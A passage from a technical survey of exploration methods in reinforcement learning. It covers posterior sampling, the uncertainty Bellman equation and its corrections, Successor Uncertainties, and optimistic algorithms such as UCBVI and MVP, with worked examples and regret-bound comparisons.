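Suppose that one try reveals c's value exactly. Trying c earns 0 on average in the first episode. After that, the learner can take the better of c and d, which earns 1.61 per episode on average. With five episodes left, this plan earns 6.44, slightly less than the 6.50 from always taking d. With six, it earns 8.05, more than the 7.80 from always taking d. The best plan is therefore to try c immediately if at least six episodes remain, and otherwise never to try it. PSRL doesn't account for how many episodes remain, so it heads for c 26% of the time even in the last episode, when the information is useless.

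PSRL can also miss actions whose only purpose is to gather information. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* illustrates this with the tiger problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the learner can listen before opening one. Each MDP the learner might sample puts the tiger behind a particular door, so listening is pointless in all of them, and a learner that follows the optimal policy for a sampled MDP never listens. In a larger search-and-rescue version of the problem, a deep-learning method based on posterior sampling failed to learn to listen, while the paper's method succeeded.

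### The cost of a joint belief

Exact Bayes-adaptive planning is intractable except in very small problems, because the learner must consider every belief it might hold. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) uses tree search to examine only some of them. The simplest version of the search updates the belief at every step inside the tree, which takes too much computation for most priors. A faster version draws one MDP at the start of each simulation and fills in its details only as the search needs them. It still converges to the optimal plan, given enough simulations.

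PSRL needs less computation, but it still has to solve a complete MDP for every draw. Goo and Hong's theorem assumes that the learner can do this exactly and can also draw from the exact posterior, which they note may be difficult for a general prior. In large problems, learning the model is also hard. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* cites a standard calculation that estimating a bell-shaped distribution to a given accuracy takes 19 samples in two dimensions and 842,000 in ten. Estimating values directly avoids this growth because a value is a single number.

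The learner can also hold a joint belief about the values themselves. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) treats each observed transition as an equation that the optimal values must satisfy. In one of its examples, the learner has a single state and can either stay there or leave for the goal. After staying once and receiving a reward of −1, the learner can infer that leaving is worth exactly 1 more than staying, but not what either is worth. Separate beliefs about the two values can't represent this. In the two-decision problem, a trip to s′ gives the equation Q*(s,a) = max(b, c), and repeating the trip gives the same equation again, so it adds no false certainty about a.

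Guo and colleagues' exact calculation sums over every possible combination of best actions in the next states. With two actions in each of 50 states, there are more than 10¹⁵ combinations. They use random sampling instead, but the total computation grows with the square of the amount of data unless they approximate further.

Separate beliefs about values can still work if the learner makes them wide enough. In *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025), the learner keeps an independent normal distribution for each state and action at each step of the episode. After n visits, its variance is 64H³/(n + 1), where H is the number of steps in an episode. For episodes of ten steps, the standard deviation after 100 visits is about 25, although no return can exceed 10. Untried actions start at the highest possible value. Each target uses the highest of several draws for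 the next action that looks best, so uncertainty about later values makes the targets for earlier states optimistic.

The resulting regret bound is only a factor of H above the best possible, ignoring logarithmic factors. Agrawal and colleagues found that a simpler version with a single draw per action in the target did better in experiments, but they couldn't prove a bound for it because an estimate at the start of an episode is high enough only if the draws at all later steps are too. If each draw has a 16% chance of being high enough, the chance that ten in a row are is about one in a hundred million. Taking the highest of several draws for every action doesn't solve this, because the errors could then grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

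## Passing uncertainty back through the Bellman equation

Agrawal and colleagues get separate beliefs to work by making them very wide. A more direct approach is to calculate each belief's width by passing uncertainty back through the Bellman equation. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) derives an equation for this and tests it on Atari games. It measures uncertainty by variance because the variances of independent errors add up along a path, while their standard deviations don't.

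### The uncertainty Bellman equation

Suppose a learner has beliefs about the mean rewards and transition probabilities of an MDP. One draw from those beliefs gives a complete MDP, and solving the ordinary Bellman equation for a fixed policy π in that MDP gives a plausible value for every action. The variance of Q^π(s,a) over many such draws is the learner's parametric uncertainty about it. O'Donoghue and colleagues derive an upper bound on this variance that needs no draws:

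1. In each drawn MDP, the value of a is a mean reward plus an average of next values. If an episode can never return to s, the reward at s has no influence on the next values. The variance of the sum is then the sum of the two variances.
2. The average runs over next states and next actions. The variance of an average is at most the average of the variances.
3. Each term of the average multiplies an uncertain probability by an uncertain value. These are also independent if the episode can't return to s, so the variance of the term splits into a part due to the probability and a part due to the value.
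4. The part due to the probability is at most the variance of that probability times the square of the highest possible return, Q_max.

Everything that depends only on beliefs about s and a goes into a local uncertainty, ν(s,a):

ν(s,a) = var(mean reward) + Q_max² Σ var(p) / E(p)

Here p is the probability of moving to a particular next state, and the sum runs over all of them. The four steps then give

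var Q^π(s,a) ≤ ν(s,a) + E[ var Q^π(s′,a′) ]

The uncertainty Bellman equation replaces the inequality with an equality:

u(s,a) = ν(s,a) + E[ u(s′,a′) ]

Nothing follows the last step, so u equals ν there, and ν is at least the true variance. Applying the inequality backward one step at a time shows that u is at least the true variance everywhere.

For the newcomer in the city example, fifty bus rides shrink ν for the ride to almost zero. But u for the ride also includes the average u of the restaurants at the harbour, and another ride doesn't change that average.

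### What the bound assumes

O'Donoghue and colleagues make three assumptions: no state recurs within an episode, mean rewards lie in a known range, and the policy is fixed. The first is mild for episodes of limited length, because giving each state a separate copy for each time step removes repeats. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) explicitly states a further condition, that beliefs about the transitions from different states are independent. This holds for a tabular model but not for a neural network, where one observation changes the predictions for many states.

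The fixed policy matters most for exploration, as the two-decision problem shows. In that problem, action a leads to s′, where action b is worth 1 and the untried action c has an uncertain value with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The alternative to a is d, which is worth 1.3. The table gives the belief about a's value under three policies at s′. The sampling policy uses Thompson sampling, so it picks c 31% of the time.

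| Choice at s′ | Mean | True standard deviation | Bound from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always b | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| The better of b and c | 1.40 | 0.83 | not covered |

If the policy always picks b, the equation passes back no uncertainty about c, and the learner never finds out what c is worth. If the policy sometimes picks c, part of c's uncertainty reaches a. Adding two standard deviations then gives 1.93 with the true figure and 2.91 with the bound, both above 1.3. The equation corrects the local calculation only if the policy gives untried actions some probability. Even then, it describes the value of that policy, while the learner needs to know about Q*.

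### Adding variances along a chain

O'Donoghue and colleagues compare their equation with the more common method of adding a bonus to each reward. In their example, a learner chooses between a short route and a long one. The learner knows where each action leads but not the mean rewards. The short route gives a single reward with variance σ². The long route passes through H states, each with an independent reward of variance σ²/H, so the total also has variance σ².

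After n trips along each route, the uncertainty about both routes is the same, with a standard deviation of σ/√n. The uncertainty Bellman equation gives this answer for the long route, because H terms of σ²/(Hn) add up to σ²/n. A learner that gives each reward a bonus equal to the standard deviation of its estimate gets a different total:

H × σ/√(Hn) = √H × σ/√n

With ten steps, the long route's total bonus is √10 (about 3.2) times too large. If σ is 1 and the learner has made 100 trips along each route, the correct bonus is 0.1 for both, but the long route gets 0.32. Its bonus falls to 0.1 only after 1,000 trips, ten times as many as the short route needs. UCRL2's confidence sets are too wide for a similar reason.

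Adding standard deviations would be correct if the errors at all ten steps always went in the same direction, because then they wouldn't cancel out. The errors are independent in a table but may be partly correlated in a neural network, in which case the right answer lies between the two calculations.

In a simulation with H = 10 and σ = 1, the short route gave an average reward of 1 and the long route 0. Over 500 runs, a learner using the uncertainty Bellman equation soon settled on the short route. A learner with per-step bonuses took much longer and had far more regret, even though the experimenters tuned the size of its bonus. The learners also chose routes differently. The first used Thompson sampling and the second added a bonus that grew with log t, so the calculation is better evidence for the √H effect than the simulation is.

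### The Atari test

For Atari games, O'Donoghue and colleagues added a second output to DQN (deep Q-network), the standard program for deep Q-learning. It learns u for each action from the one-step target

ν(s,a) + γ²u(s′,a′)

The discount is squared because multiplying a value by γ multiplies its variance by γ². The method computes ν as the square of LinUCB's bonus, treating the network's last hidden layer as a fixed list of features. The program chooses an action by drawing one value per action from a normal distribution with mean Q and variance proportional to u, then taking the action with the highest draw. The extra output slows training by only about 10%.

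This version no longer has the guarantee. O'Donoghue and colleagues list violations of every assumption except bounded rewards: Atari games can revisit states, the policy keeps changing, ν is only approximated, and the equation isn't solved exactly. The two outputs also refer to different policies, since Q estimates the optimal value and u describes the uncertainty under the current policy.

Each program trained on 57 games for 200 million frames, with three random seeds per game. One program used the one-step target for u, and another summed ν over 150 steps before each update. Both used ordinary one-step Q-learning for the values. A third program received the square root of ν as an extra reward and explored with ε-greedy. In the table, 0 is random play and 100 is an expert human.

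| Program | Median score | Mean score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with ε-greedy | 79 | 689 | 21 |
| DQN with reward bonus | 77 | 473 | 24 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, one-step | 95 | 776 | 26 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, n-step | 126 | 440 | 35 |

The means depend heavily on one game, Atlantis, where plain DQN scored 287 times the human level. Without Atlantis, the n-step version would have the highest mean as well as the highest median.

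These results show that the whole method works better than ε-greedy, but not how much of the improvement comes from passing uncertainty back. Measuring that would require testing a program that sampled with the local uncertainty ν alone, which O'Donoghue and colleagues didn't do. Comparing the method with the reward-bonus program doesn't isolate this effect either, because the two differ in how they choose actions as well as in how they combine uncertainty over time.

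Comparing the one-step and n-step versions is more informative, because they differ only in how far each update carries the uncertainty. In Freeway, the one-step version scored 0 and the n-step version 126, compared with 81 for DQN. In Enduro, the respective scores were 10, 154 and 92. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for its rare rewards, the one-step version did better at first. It learned to score about 500 points, picking up a key and entering the second room, while the n-step version scored almost nothing. In a longer run of 500 million frames with more exploration, the n-step version reached about 3,000 points.

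### Why sampling can ignore the variances

Janz, Hron and colleagues (2019), in *Successor Uncertainties*, proved that correct variances are not enough if the learner explores by sampling. Their Proposition 1 concerns a learner that draws a value for every action in every state and then follows the highest draws. It has two conditions:

- The draws are independent of each other, including draws for different states.
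- Within each state, the beliefs about all the actions are symmetric around the same number.

The learner then follows any given path of L steps with probability at most 2^(−L).

We can prove this by comparing an action's chance of drawing the highest value in a state with its chance of drawing the lowest. Reflecting every action's draw around their common centre, so that a draw of 3 above the centre becomes 3 below, turns each case where the action is highest into one where it is lowest. By symmetry, the reflected cases are just as likely as the originals, so the two chances are equal. The action can't be both highest and lowest, so neither chance exceeds one half. Draws in different states are independent, so the probabilities of success in each state multiply.

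The proof doesn't depend on the size of the variances. If the belief about one action has a standard deviation of 10 and the belief about another has 0.1, each still has the higher draw half the time, because the more uncertain action's draws are as likely to be far below the centre as far above it.

The conditions are realistic when rewards are rare. Janz and colleagues use a tree in which the learner must go up L times in a row to get a reward of 1, and going down at any point ends the episode with no reward. Until the learner first gets that reward, every reward it sees is 0, so it has no reason to expect more from one action than from the other.

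The uncertainty Bellman equation does give the right signal here. Suppose the learner knows where each action leads, and its belief about each untried reward has mean 0 and variance 1. If u averages over a policy that picks both actions equally often, u is 1 for going down and between 2 and 3 for going up in every state except the last, because more unknown rewards may follow. An optimistic learner that adds a multiple of √u to each mean goes up until the last state, where the two actions tie. If it picks the wrong one, the variance for that action halves (assuming rewards have a noise variance of 1), and it picks the other in the next episode. It therefore gets the reward within two episodes, however long the path is. A learner that samples independently from the same beliefs needs 1,024 episodes on average when L = 10 and about a million when L = 20.

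Janz and colleagues accept this difference, calling propagation "a desirable property when using Upper Confidence Bounds", because such methods use only means and variances. Their result therefore counts against O'Donoghue and colleagues' way of choosing actions more than against the equation, and hardly at all against optimism with an explicit bonus. The problem doesn't appear in the route example because the learner there makes only one choice, so its draws don't have to be consistent with each other.

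Their Proposition 2 is that sampling doesn't need correct variances either. If you multiply every drawn value by 10, the variances become 100 times larger, but the highest draw in each state stays the highest, so the learner behaves exactly as before. Its variances, however, no longer fit the Bellman equation. The published proof uses independent draws in each state, which can miss correlations between choices in different states. Rescaling the original draws is enough to prove the claim.

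### Ways around the 2^(−L) limit

Starting with high estimates breaks the symmetry. If every untried action starts at the highest possible return, any lower return reduces the estimate for the action taken, and the next draw favours the alternative. Agrawal and colleagues, whose learner also draws its values independently, start their estimates this way. In their preliminary experiments on a chain, a simple version of their method did better than Jin and colleagues' optimistic Q-learning. Janz and colleagues argue that the effect can fade quickly in a neural network, because training on the actions the learner has tried also lowers the estimates for actions it hasn't tried.

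The Double Uncertain Value Network may have benefited from something similar. Janz and colleagues list it among the methods their objection applies to, yet it occasionally found the reward at the end of a random chain of 100 states. Under the conditions of Proposition 1, it would have done no better there than acting at random, which would almost never reach the reward, so at least one of the conditions must not have held. Perhaps its estimates were higher for actions it hadn't tried, or its shared weights correlated the draws in different states.

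Janz and colleagues prefer correlated draws as the remedy. Suppose the learner in the tree is sure that going down gives no reward and that going up gives none before the last step. The only unknown is the last reward, x, and the belief about x is symmetric around 0. The value of going up in any state is then x multiplied by the chance of reaching the end from there. If the learner draws a single x and computes all the values from it, they are either all positive or all negative, so it goes up all the way in half of its episodes, whatever the path length L. If it drew each state's value independently, with the same variance as before, the probability of going up all the way would be 2^(−L).

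Posterior sampling over MDPs gets these correlations automatically, because it computes every value from the same drawn MDP. Janz and colleagues' own method, Successor Uncertainties, gets them without drawing an MDP. It writes each action value as a product of two lists of numbers:

Q^π(s,a) = ψ(s,a)ᵀw

In the tabular case, ψ(s,a) lists the expected discounted number of future visits to each state-action pair after taking a in s, and w lists the mean reward of each pair. The learner estimates ψ with ordinary one-step updates and maintains a joint posterior over w by Bayesian linear regression on observed rewards. One draw of w sets all the action values, so two actions that tend to lead to the same poorly known state get high values in the same draws.

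Janz and colleagues prove that this helps in the tree. If the learner has explored at random so far and has gone up in all the earlier states, it is more likely than not to go up again. The probability that this guarantee fails falls exponentially with the number of visits to the current state. But the method treats the observed transition frequencies as exact, so it may underestimate uncertainty. It also computes ψ for a single policy, so it leaves out uncertainty about what the learner will do later.

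### The tree and Atari results

Janz and colleagues ran each method five times on trees of different sizes, with up to 5,000 episodes per run. The uncertainty Bellman equation with sampling did no better than choosing at random, as Proposition 1 predicts. Neither did Bayesian Deep Q-Networks, which samples from a Bayesian linear model on top of learned features. Successor Uncertainties learned large trees. So did Bootstrapped DQN, whose separate networks each give a consistent set of values for all states, but it needed about 25 times as much computation.

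In these trees, as in Moerland and colleagues' main chain, a separate random choice for each state fixed which of the two actions is right. Many earlier tests made the same action right in every state, and Janz and colleagues show how misleading that can be. When the same action is always right, a Bayesian network with a single hidden neuron, whose output is always positive, solves a tree of any size in half of its first attempts. It draws one weight per action and takes the action with the higher weight in every state, so it can explore the whole path without using any information about where it is.

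On 49 Atari games, with 200 million frames and three seeds, the median scores were as follows, with 1 as human level:

| Method | Median | Share of games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Successor Uncertainties | 2.09 | 78% |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 1.60 | 67% |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation | 1.07 | 51% |
| DQN with ε-greedy | 1.00 | 49% |

Successor Uncertainties beat the uncertainty Bellman equation on 43 of the 49 games, though it scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The comparison appears to use O'Donoghue and colleagues' weaker one-step version of the equation, because the scores given for it, 0 in *Freeway* and 499 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, match that version and not the n-step one. That choice is defensible because Successor Uncertainties also updates one step at a time, but it probably overstates the advantage over the best form of the equation. Janz and colleagues took the other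 methods' scores from published results, and they didn't test a version of their own method without the correlations. The tree is better evidence that correlations matter, because the theory predicts which methods should fail there.

### Correcting the variance

The bound from the uncertainty Bellman equation can be much too high. In *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), Imagawa, Hiraoka and Tsuruoka note that the formula for ν that guarantees the bound is too loose in most cases, so O'Donoghue and colleagues chose the scale of ν by hand. Markou and Rasmussen found in 2019 that the loose bound increased regret in small exploration problems, according to Luis and colleagues. In 2020, Zhou and colleagues tightened the bound by replacing ν with a smaller local term.

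Part of the remaining error comes from averaging variances over the policy's choices. In the two-decision problem, the sampling policy picks c 31% of the time, so an error of 1 in c's value changes a's value by only 0.31. The variance of a's value should include 0.31² of c's variance, or about 10%. The uncertainty Bellman equation includes 31% of it, which gives 1.23 instead of 0.38.

Luis and colleagues found a local term that makes the equation exact. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) gives it for action values as a difference between two variances:

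- the variance of the next action value over next states and actions, using the learner's average beliefs
- the same variance within each plausible MDP, averaged over all of them

In the two-decision problem, the average values at s′ are 1 for b and 0 for c, and their variance under the sampling policy is 0.21. Within a single plausible MDP, c may be worth 3 or −3, so the values differ more, and their variance averages 1.07. The local term is 0.21 − 1.07, or about −0.85. Adding it to the 1.23 from the next step gives 0.38, the correct variance. The negative term removes spread that comes from the policy's random choices rather than from lack of data. Luis and colleagues give an example with random transitions in which the true variance is 15.7 and Zhou and colleagues' bound is 21.3, about 36% too high. The bound equals the true variance if the policy and every plausible MDP are deterministic.

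### Propagated uncertainty with an explicit bonus

Luis and colleagues combined their equation with optimism instead of sampling. Their learner picks the policy that maximises the mean value plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They tested it on DeepSea, an L × L grid where the learner starts at the top left and moves down one row each step. The only large reward is at the bottom right, so the learner must go right every time to reach it, and each move right carries a small penalty. Over 1,000 episodes with five seeds, every optimistic method learned faster than PSRL, and the exact equation had the lowest regret at every grid size. It also beat PSRL in a grid of seven connected rooms, where states can recur and the theorem's assumptions fail.

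Both results support the distinction Janz and colleagues draw. PSRL has the correlations that sampling needs, but an optimistic learner with good variances outperformed PSRL without having those correlations. Earlier comparisons had favoured PSRL over optimistic methods like UCRL2.

To use the exact equation, however, the learner must keep beliefs about the MDP, draw several MDPs and solve a Bellman equation for each, so this isn't one of the model-free methods that Moerland and colleagues had in mind. In larger problems the equation's assumptions fail and it can give a negative variance. Luis and colleagues therefore usually replace negative local terms with zero, which makes the result inexact but keeps it below Zhou and colleagues' bound. Their deep-learning version did well on a pendulum task with sparse rewards and slightly better than other methods on three simulated walking tasks.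 A version that averaged over several models and used no optimism was a strong competitor on all of these tasks.

Imagawa and colleagues applied the original equation to a model-free learner, again with an explicit bonus. They used proximal policy optimization, which changes the policy in small steps and so should help keep the uncertainty estimates stable. They took local uncertainty from the novelty signal of random network distillation (RND), which measures how badly one network predicts the output of another, fixed network in a given state. In a small grid with two noisy goals, passing this signal back as a variance worked better than RND's usual practice of adding it to the reward, and exact visit counts worked better still. On six Atari games, the only improvement they report is faster learning in *Frostbite*, and it was smaller than the improvement in the grid.

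In *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025) extend the idea from variances to whole distributions of values. They note that practical algorithms treat the uncertainty in their targets in different ways, and that it was unclear whether these algorithms would converge. They describe several of them with one Bellman operator and prove that it is a contraction, meaning that each application brings any two starting points closer together, so repeated updates converge. In *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2025) pass uncertainty back through a search tree, which ordinary tree search doesn't do, when the program has learned its model of the environment from limited data.

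In a deep network, the way a learner passes uncertainty back can also disturb the values. Diaz-Bone and colleagues study networks that add a fixed random function, g, to a trainable one. Training cancels g where there are data, and the part that remains elsewhere indicates uncertainty. With ordinary one-step targets, however, the trainable part has to fit an altered reward:

r + γg(s′,a′) − g(s,a)

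If the true reward is 0, γ is 1, and g is 2 at the current state-action pair and −1 at the next, the trainable part is trained as if the reward were −3. Such differences act like noise in the rewards, and bootstrapping spreads them to other states.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues separate the two jobs. One network learns values from real rewards alone, another learns to cancel g, and a third passes back whatever the second has not yet cancelled. On a pole swing-up task with a fixed policy, this gave more accurate values than ordinary training, and uncertainty that better matched the actual errors.

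They then passed back the absolute values of the uncancelled remainders, a change that suits only an optimistic learner. The remainders can be positive or negative, and passing them back with their signs preserves a full distribution of plausible values. Using absolute values loses that distribution but led to better exploration in a maze and on a simulated running task. Because absolute values can't cancel out, they add up along a path the way standard deviations do. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' route example, they would overstate the long route's uncertainty by a factor of √H.

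That inflation should matter less in the maze and running task, where the learner had no rewards to give up by exploring too much. But on two control tasks with rewards, the full method also had a higher return than RND, Thompson sampling over an ensemble, a model-based optimistic method and a learner that explored only through random actions. Each result is an average over five seeds, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues offer no guarantee for the uncertainty estimates or the exploration.

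## Where optimism provably transfers

Diaz-Bone and colleagues have no guarantee that their learner explores well. Several optimistic algorithms do have such guarantees for MDPs small enough to store in a table, and the best of them perform as well in the worst case as any algorithm can. Premises 2 to 4 therefore don't prove that optimism can't work outside bandits.

*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) introduced UCBVI ("upper confidence bound value iteration"), one of the simplest optimistic algorithms. It learns in episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. For every state and action, it counts how often each next state followed. Before each episode, it uses these counts to compute an upper bound on every optimal value. During the episode, it takes the action with the highest bound in each state.

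### Working backwards from the last step

UCBVI starts at the last step of the episode and works back to the first. Let V̄ₕ₊₁(s′) be its upper bound on the value of state s′ at step h + 1, and let P̂V̄ₕ₊₁ be the average of these bounds over the next states that have followed action a in state s. The bound for a is then

Q̄ₕ(s,a) = min( r̂ + P̂V̄ₕ₊₁ + b, H )

Here r̂ is the estimated reward and b is the bonus. The bound for the state, V̄ₕ(s), is the highest Q̄ₕ(s,a) over all actions. The bonus has to be large enough that

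r̂ + P̂V*ₕ₊₁ + b ≥ r + PV*ₕ₊₁

where r and P are the true reward and transition probabilities, and V* is the true optimal value. If this holds for every state, action and step, none of the bounds is too low:

1. Nothing follows the last step, so V̄ and V* are both 0 after it.
2. Suppose that V̄ₕ₊₁(s′) is at least V*ₕ₊₁(s′) for every state s′.
3. Averaging preserves the order, so P̂V̄ₕ₊₁ is at least P̂V*ₕ₊₁.
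4. Adding r̂ and b to both gives r̂ + P̂V̄ₕ₊₁ + b ≥ r̂ + P̂V*ₕ₊₁ + b. By the condition on the bonus, the right-hand side is at least r + PV*ₕ₊₁, which equals Q*ₕ(s,a) by the Bellman equation.
5. No return can exceed H, so the cap does no harm. Every Q̄ₕ(s,a) is therefore at least Q*ₕ(s,a), and V̄ₕ is at least V*ₕ. The supposition in step 2 now holds one step earlier, and the argument repeats back to the start of the episode.

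The condition on the bonus involves V*, not V̄, so the bonus doesn't have to cover changes in V̄ during learning. The learner doesn't know V*, but V* never changes, so the learner is averaging samples of a fixed quantity, as in a bandit. The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality then gives a bonus proportional to H/√n after n visits, which is UCB1's bonus scaled to returns between 0 and H. UCBVI also avoids out-of-date targets, because it stores counts and recomputes every target from them. Jin and colleagues' Q-learning relies on the same induction but stores only values, so it needs a special step size.

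The induction also passes uncertainty back without a separate rule. In the two-decision problem, suppose the learner knows only that no return can exceed 4. Its bound for the untried action c is 4, so its bounds for s′ and a are also 4. Another thousand trips that end in b would not change these bounds, whereas the local calculation gave a bound of 1.2 for a after the first hundred. The learner therefore passes up the certain 1.3, goes to s′ and tries c. Premise 4 is false of this algorithm, and Premise 3 holds automatically, since the bound for a can't fall until the learner knows more about c.

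### From upper bounds to low regret

Upper bounds alone don't make a learner efficient, because a learner that rated everything at H forever would also satisfy the induction. The regret in an episode is V*₁ minus the true value of the policy the learner follows. Since V̄₁ is at least V*₁, the regret is at most V̄₁ minus that true value. V̄₁ and the true value refer to the same actions, so we can subtract one Bellman equation from the other at each step. This leaves the sum of the bonuses along the path, plus estimation errors of about the same size.

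The learner can therefore lose a lot only in episodes where it takes actions it has rarely tried in the states it reaches, and each try shrinks that action's bonus. If the bonus on the nth try is H/√n, the bonuses for one action in one state add up to at most 2H√N over N tries. With T steps spread across S states and A actions, the total is at most 2H√(SAT). This matches the regret bound of UCBVI with its simpler bonus, apart from constants, logarithms and a term that matters less as T grows.

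A bonus of H/√n at every step is larger than necessary because it allows for next-state values that vary over the whole range from 0 to H. Azar and colleagues base the bonus on the variance of those values instead. If rewards are deterministic, these variances add up over an episode to the variance of the return, which is at most H². If every action on the path has been tried n times, the bonuses then add up to about H√H/√n instead of H²/√n, which for ten steps is 32/√n instead of 100/√n. As *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, this removes a factor of √H from the regret, which then matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

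The variance complicates the induction, however, because overestimating the value of a next state can lower the bound on the action's value. Suppose an action leads equally often to two states whose values are 0 and 4, and the bonus is two standard deviations. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 2, so the bound is 6. If the learner overestimates the first state's value as 4, the average rises to 4 but the standard deviation drops to 0, so the bound falls to 4.

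Azar and colleagues add a further bonus to make up for this. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, solve the problem more neatly by choosing the constants in the bonus so that raising a next-state value can never lower the result. They call their algorithm Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP).

### Comparing the regret bounds

UCB1's logarithmic bound isn't directly comparable with these results because it depends on the gaps between the best arm's mean reward and the others', while the MDP bounds hold for the worst possible gaps. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, writes UCB1's bound as 8A ln T / Δ + 5A for A arms, where Δ is the smallest gap, so it becomes useless when another arm is almost as good as the best. To get a worst-case bound for a bandit, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement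 Learning*, divide the arms at some gap x. Arms with gaps smaller than x add at most xT to the regret in total, and the others add about A ln T / x. Choosing x to balance the two gives a regret bound of about √(AT ln T).

The oldest MDP algorithm in the table is UCRL2, from *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010). It works without episodes, and its bound depends on the diameter D, where the learner can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. The other rows have K episodes of H steps. The table omits constants and logarithms, and for UCBVI and Q-learning it also omits terms that matter less as K grows.

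| Algorithm | Assumptions | Regret | Factor above the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | Bandit, fixed mean payoffs | √(AT) | 1 |
| UCRL2 | Diameter D, no episodes | DS√(AT) | at least H√S |
| UCBVI, variance bonus | Rewards from 0 to 1, same transitions at every step | H√(SAK) | 1 |
| Optimistic Q-learning, variance bonus | Rewards from 0 to 1, transitions may differ between steps | H²√(SAK) | √H |
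| MVP | Total reward at most 1, same transitions at every step | √(SAK) + S²A | 1 |

The last column compares the four MDP algorithms in the same episodic setting, where rewards range from 0 to 1 and transitions may differ between steps. No algorithm can guarantee regret below about √(SAH³K) in this setting once K is large. With ten states and ten steps, UCRL2's bound is at least 32 times higher than this limit, and Q-learning's is about 3 times higher. Average regret per episode falls as 1/√K, so by these bounds UCRL2 needs at least 1,000 times as many episodes as an algorithm that reaches the limit to guarantee the same average regret, and Q-learning needs about 10 times as many.

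Logarithmic regret is possible in MDPs too. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) cites a proof by Yang and colleagues that optimistic Q-learning achieves it when a fixed gap separates the best action from the others.

Random exploration does far worse in theory. Jin and colleagues show that Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration and estimates that start at zero can have regret of order min(T, A^(H/2)). With two actions (A = 2) and 60 steps per episode (H = 60), regret could grow linearly for about the first billion steps. In bandit simulations by Auer and colleagues, by contrast, a well-tuned ε-greedy rule usually beat UCB1. The theoretical case for optimism is thus stronger in MDPs than in bandits, the opposite of what one would expect from Premise 5.

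Moerland and colleagues were concerned with model-free learners, for which the theory is less complete. Storing a model takes memory proportional to S²AH, whereas Q-learning needs only SAH. For 1,000 states, ten actions and 100 steps, that is a billion numbers compared with a million. Later work used variance reduction to remove Q-learning's extra √H. The learner splits each next-state value into a fixed reference value and a small correction. Because the reference is fixed, the learner can average it over all its data, and only the correction has to rely on recent targets. According to Chen and colleagues, the best such algorithm still needs an initial number of samples that grows as SA times a power of H before its guarantee becomes optimal. It is not yet known whether a model-free method can be optimal for every amount of data.

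### How soon the guarantees apply

The original bounds require enormous amounts of data to be informative. For an MDP with ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, and a guarantee that holds with 90% probability, the bound that Azar and colleagues give for the variance bonus, with all its constants, exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first six billion episodes. The algorithm may well learn much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. For the simpler bonus, *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) reduces the constant in the slower-growing term from 250 to about 7. It also corrects the original theorem, which understated by a factor of H how much data the learner needs before the main term dominates.

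Much of the excess arises because the learner computes V̄ from the same data as the transition frequencies P̂, so the proof can't treat V̄ as fixed when it bounds the error in P̂V̄. The proof for UCBVI replaces V̄ with V* and bounds the difference separately, which adds a term proportional to S²A.

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids that term with a modified MVP, which updates its model of an action only when the number of visits doubles. This leaves few enough possible update histories for the proof to cover them all at once. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is the smaller of √(SAH³K) and HK for every K ≥ 1, and no algorithm can do better. Chen and colleagues write that this is still the only algorithm with such a guarantee. They also note that nobody knows whether UCBVI needs its long initial period or whether the proof is just loose.

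The same result shows that exploration need not require much extra data. To find a policy within ε of the best, MVP needs about SAH⁴/ε² observed transitions. In the worst case, a learner that can use a simulator to jump to any state and try any action there needs the same number, up to logarithmic factors.

### Is reinforcement learning harder than bandits?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is at most slightly harder than bandits, measured by the data a learner needs. They compare an MDP with a contextual bandit that has S possible situations and A actions, where no algorithm can guarantee regret below about √(SAK). To make the comparison fair, they limit the total reward in each episode to 1, regardless of its length. MVP's regret is then at most about √(SAK) + S²A, and H appears only in logarithmic factors.

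In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes must grow in proportion to H. Wang and colleagues refuted this in 2020 with an algorithm that needs about S⁵A⁴/ε³ episodes and exponential computing time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this formula gives 1.6 billion episodes for ten states, two actions and ε = 0.1, while MVP's gives about 4,000.

The S²A term is negligible only after about S³A episodes, which is 2,000 in this example but ten million with 100 states and ten actions. The answer also assumes that the transitions are the same at every step. If they can differ, the learner has to learn each step's transitions separately, and regret rises by a factor of √H.

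The lower bound helps explain why MDPs are not much harder than bandits. In the proof by Chen and colleagues, an episode begins in one of S/2 states that give a reward of 1 per step. Every action has a chance of about 1/H of ending the rewards for the rest of the episode, and at each step one action is slightly safer than the others. The learner must find that action separately for each starting state and each step, so the task consists of SH/2 bandit problems. Up to logarithmic factors, no finite MDP of the same size is harder than this collection of bandits.

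### Why a linear Q* is not enough

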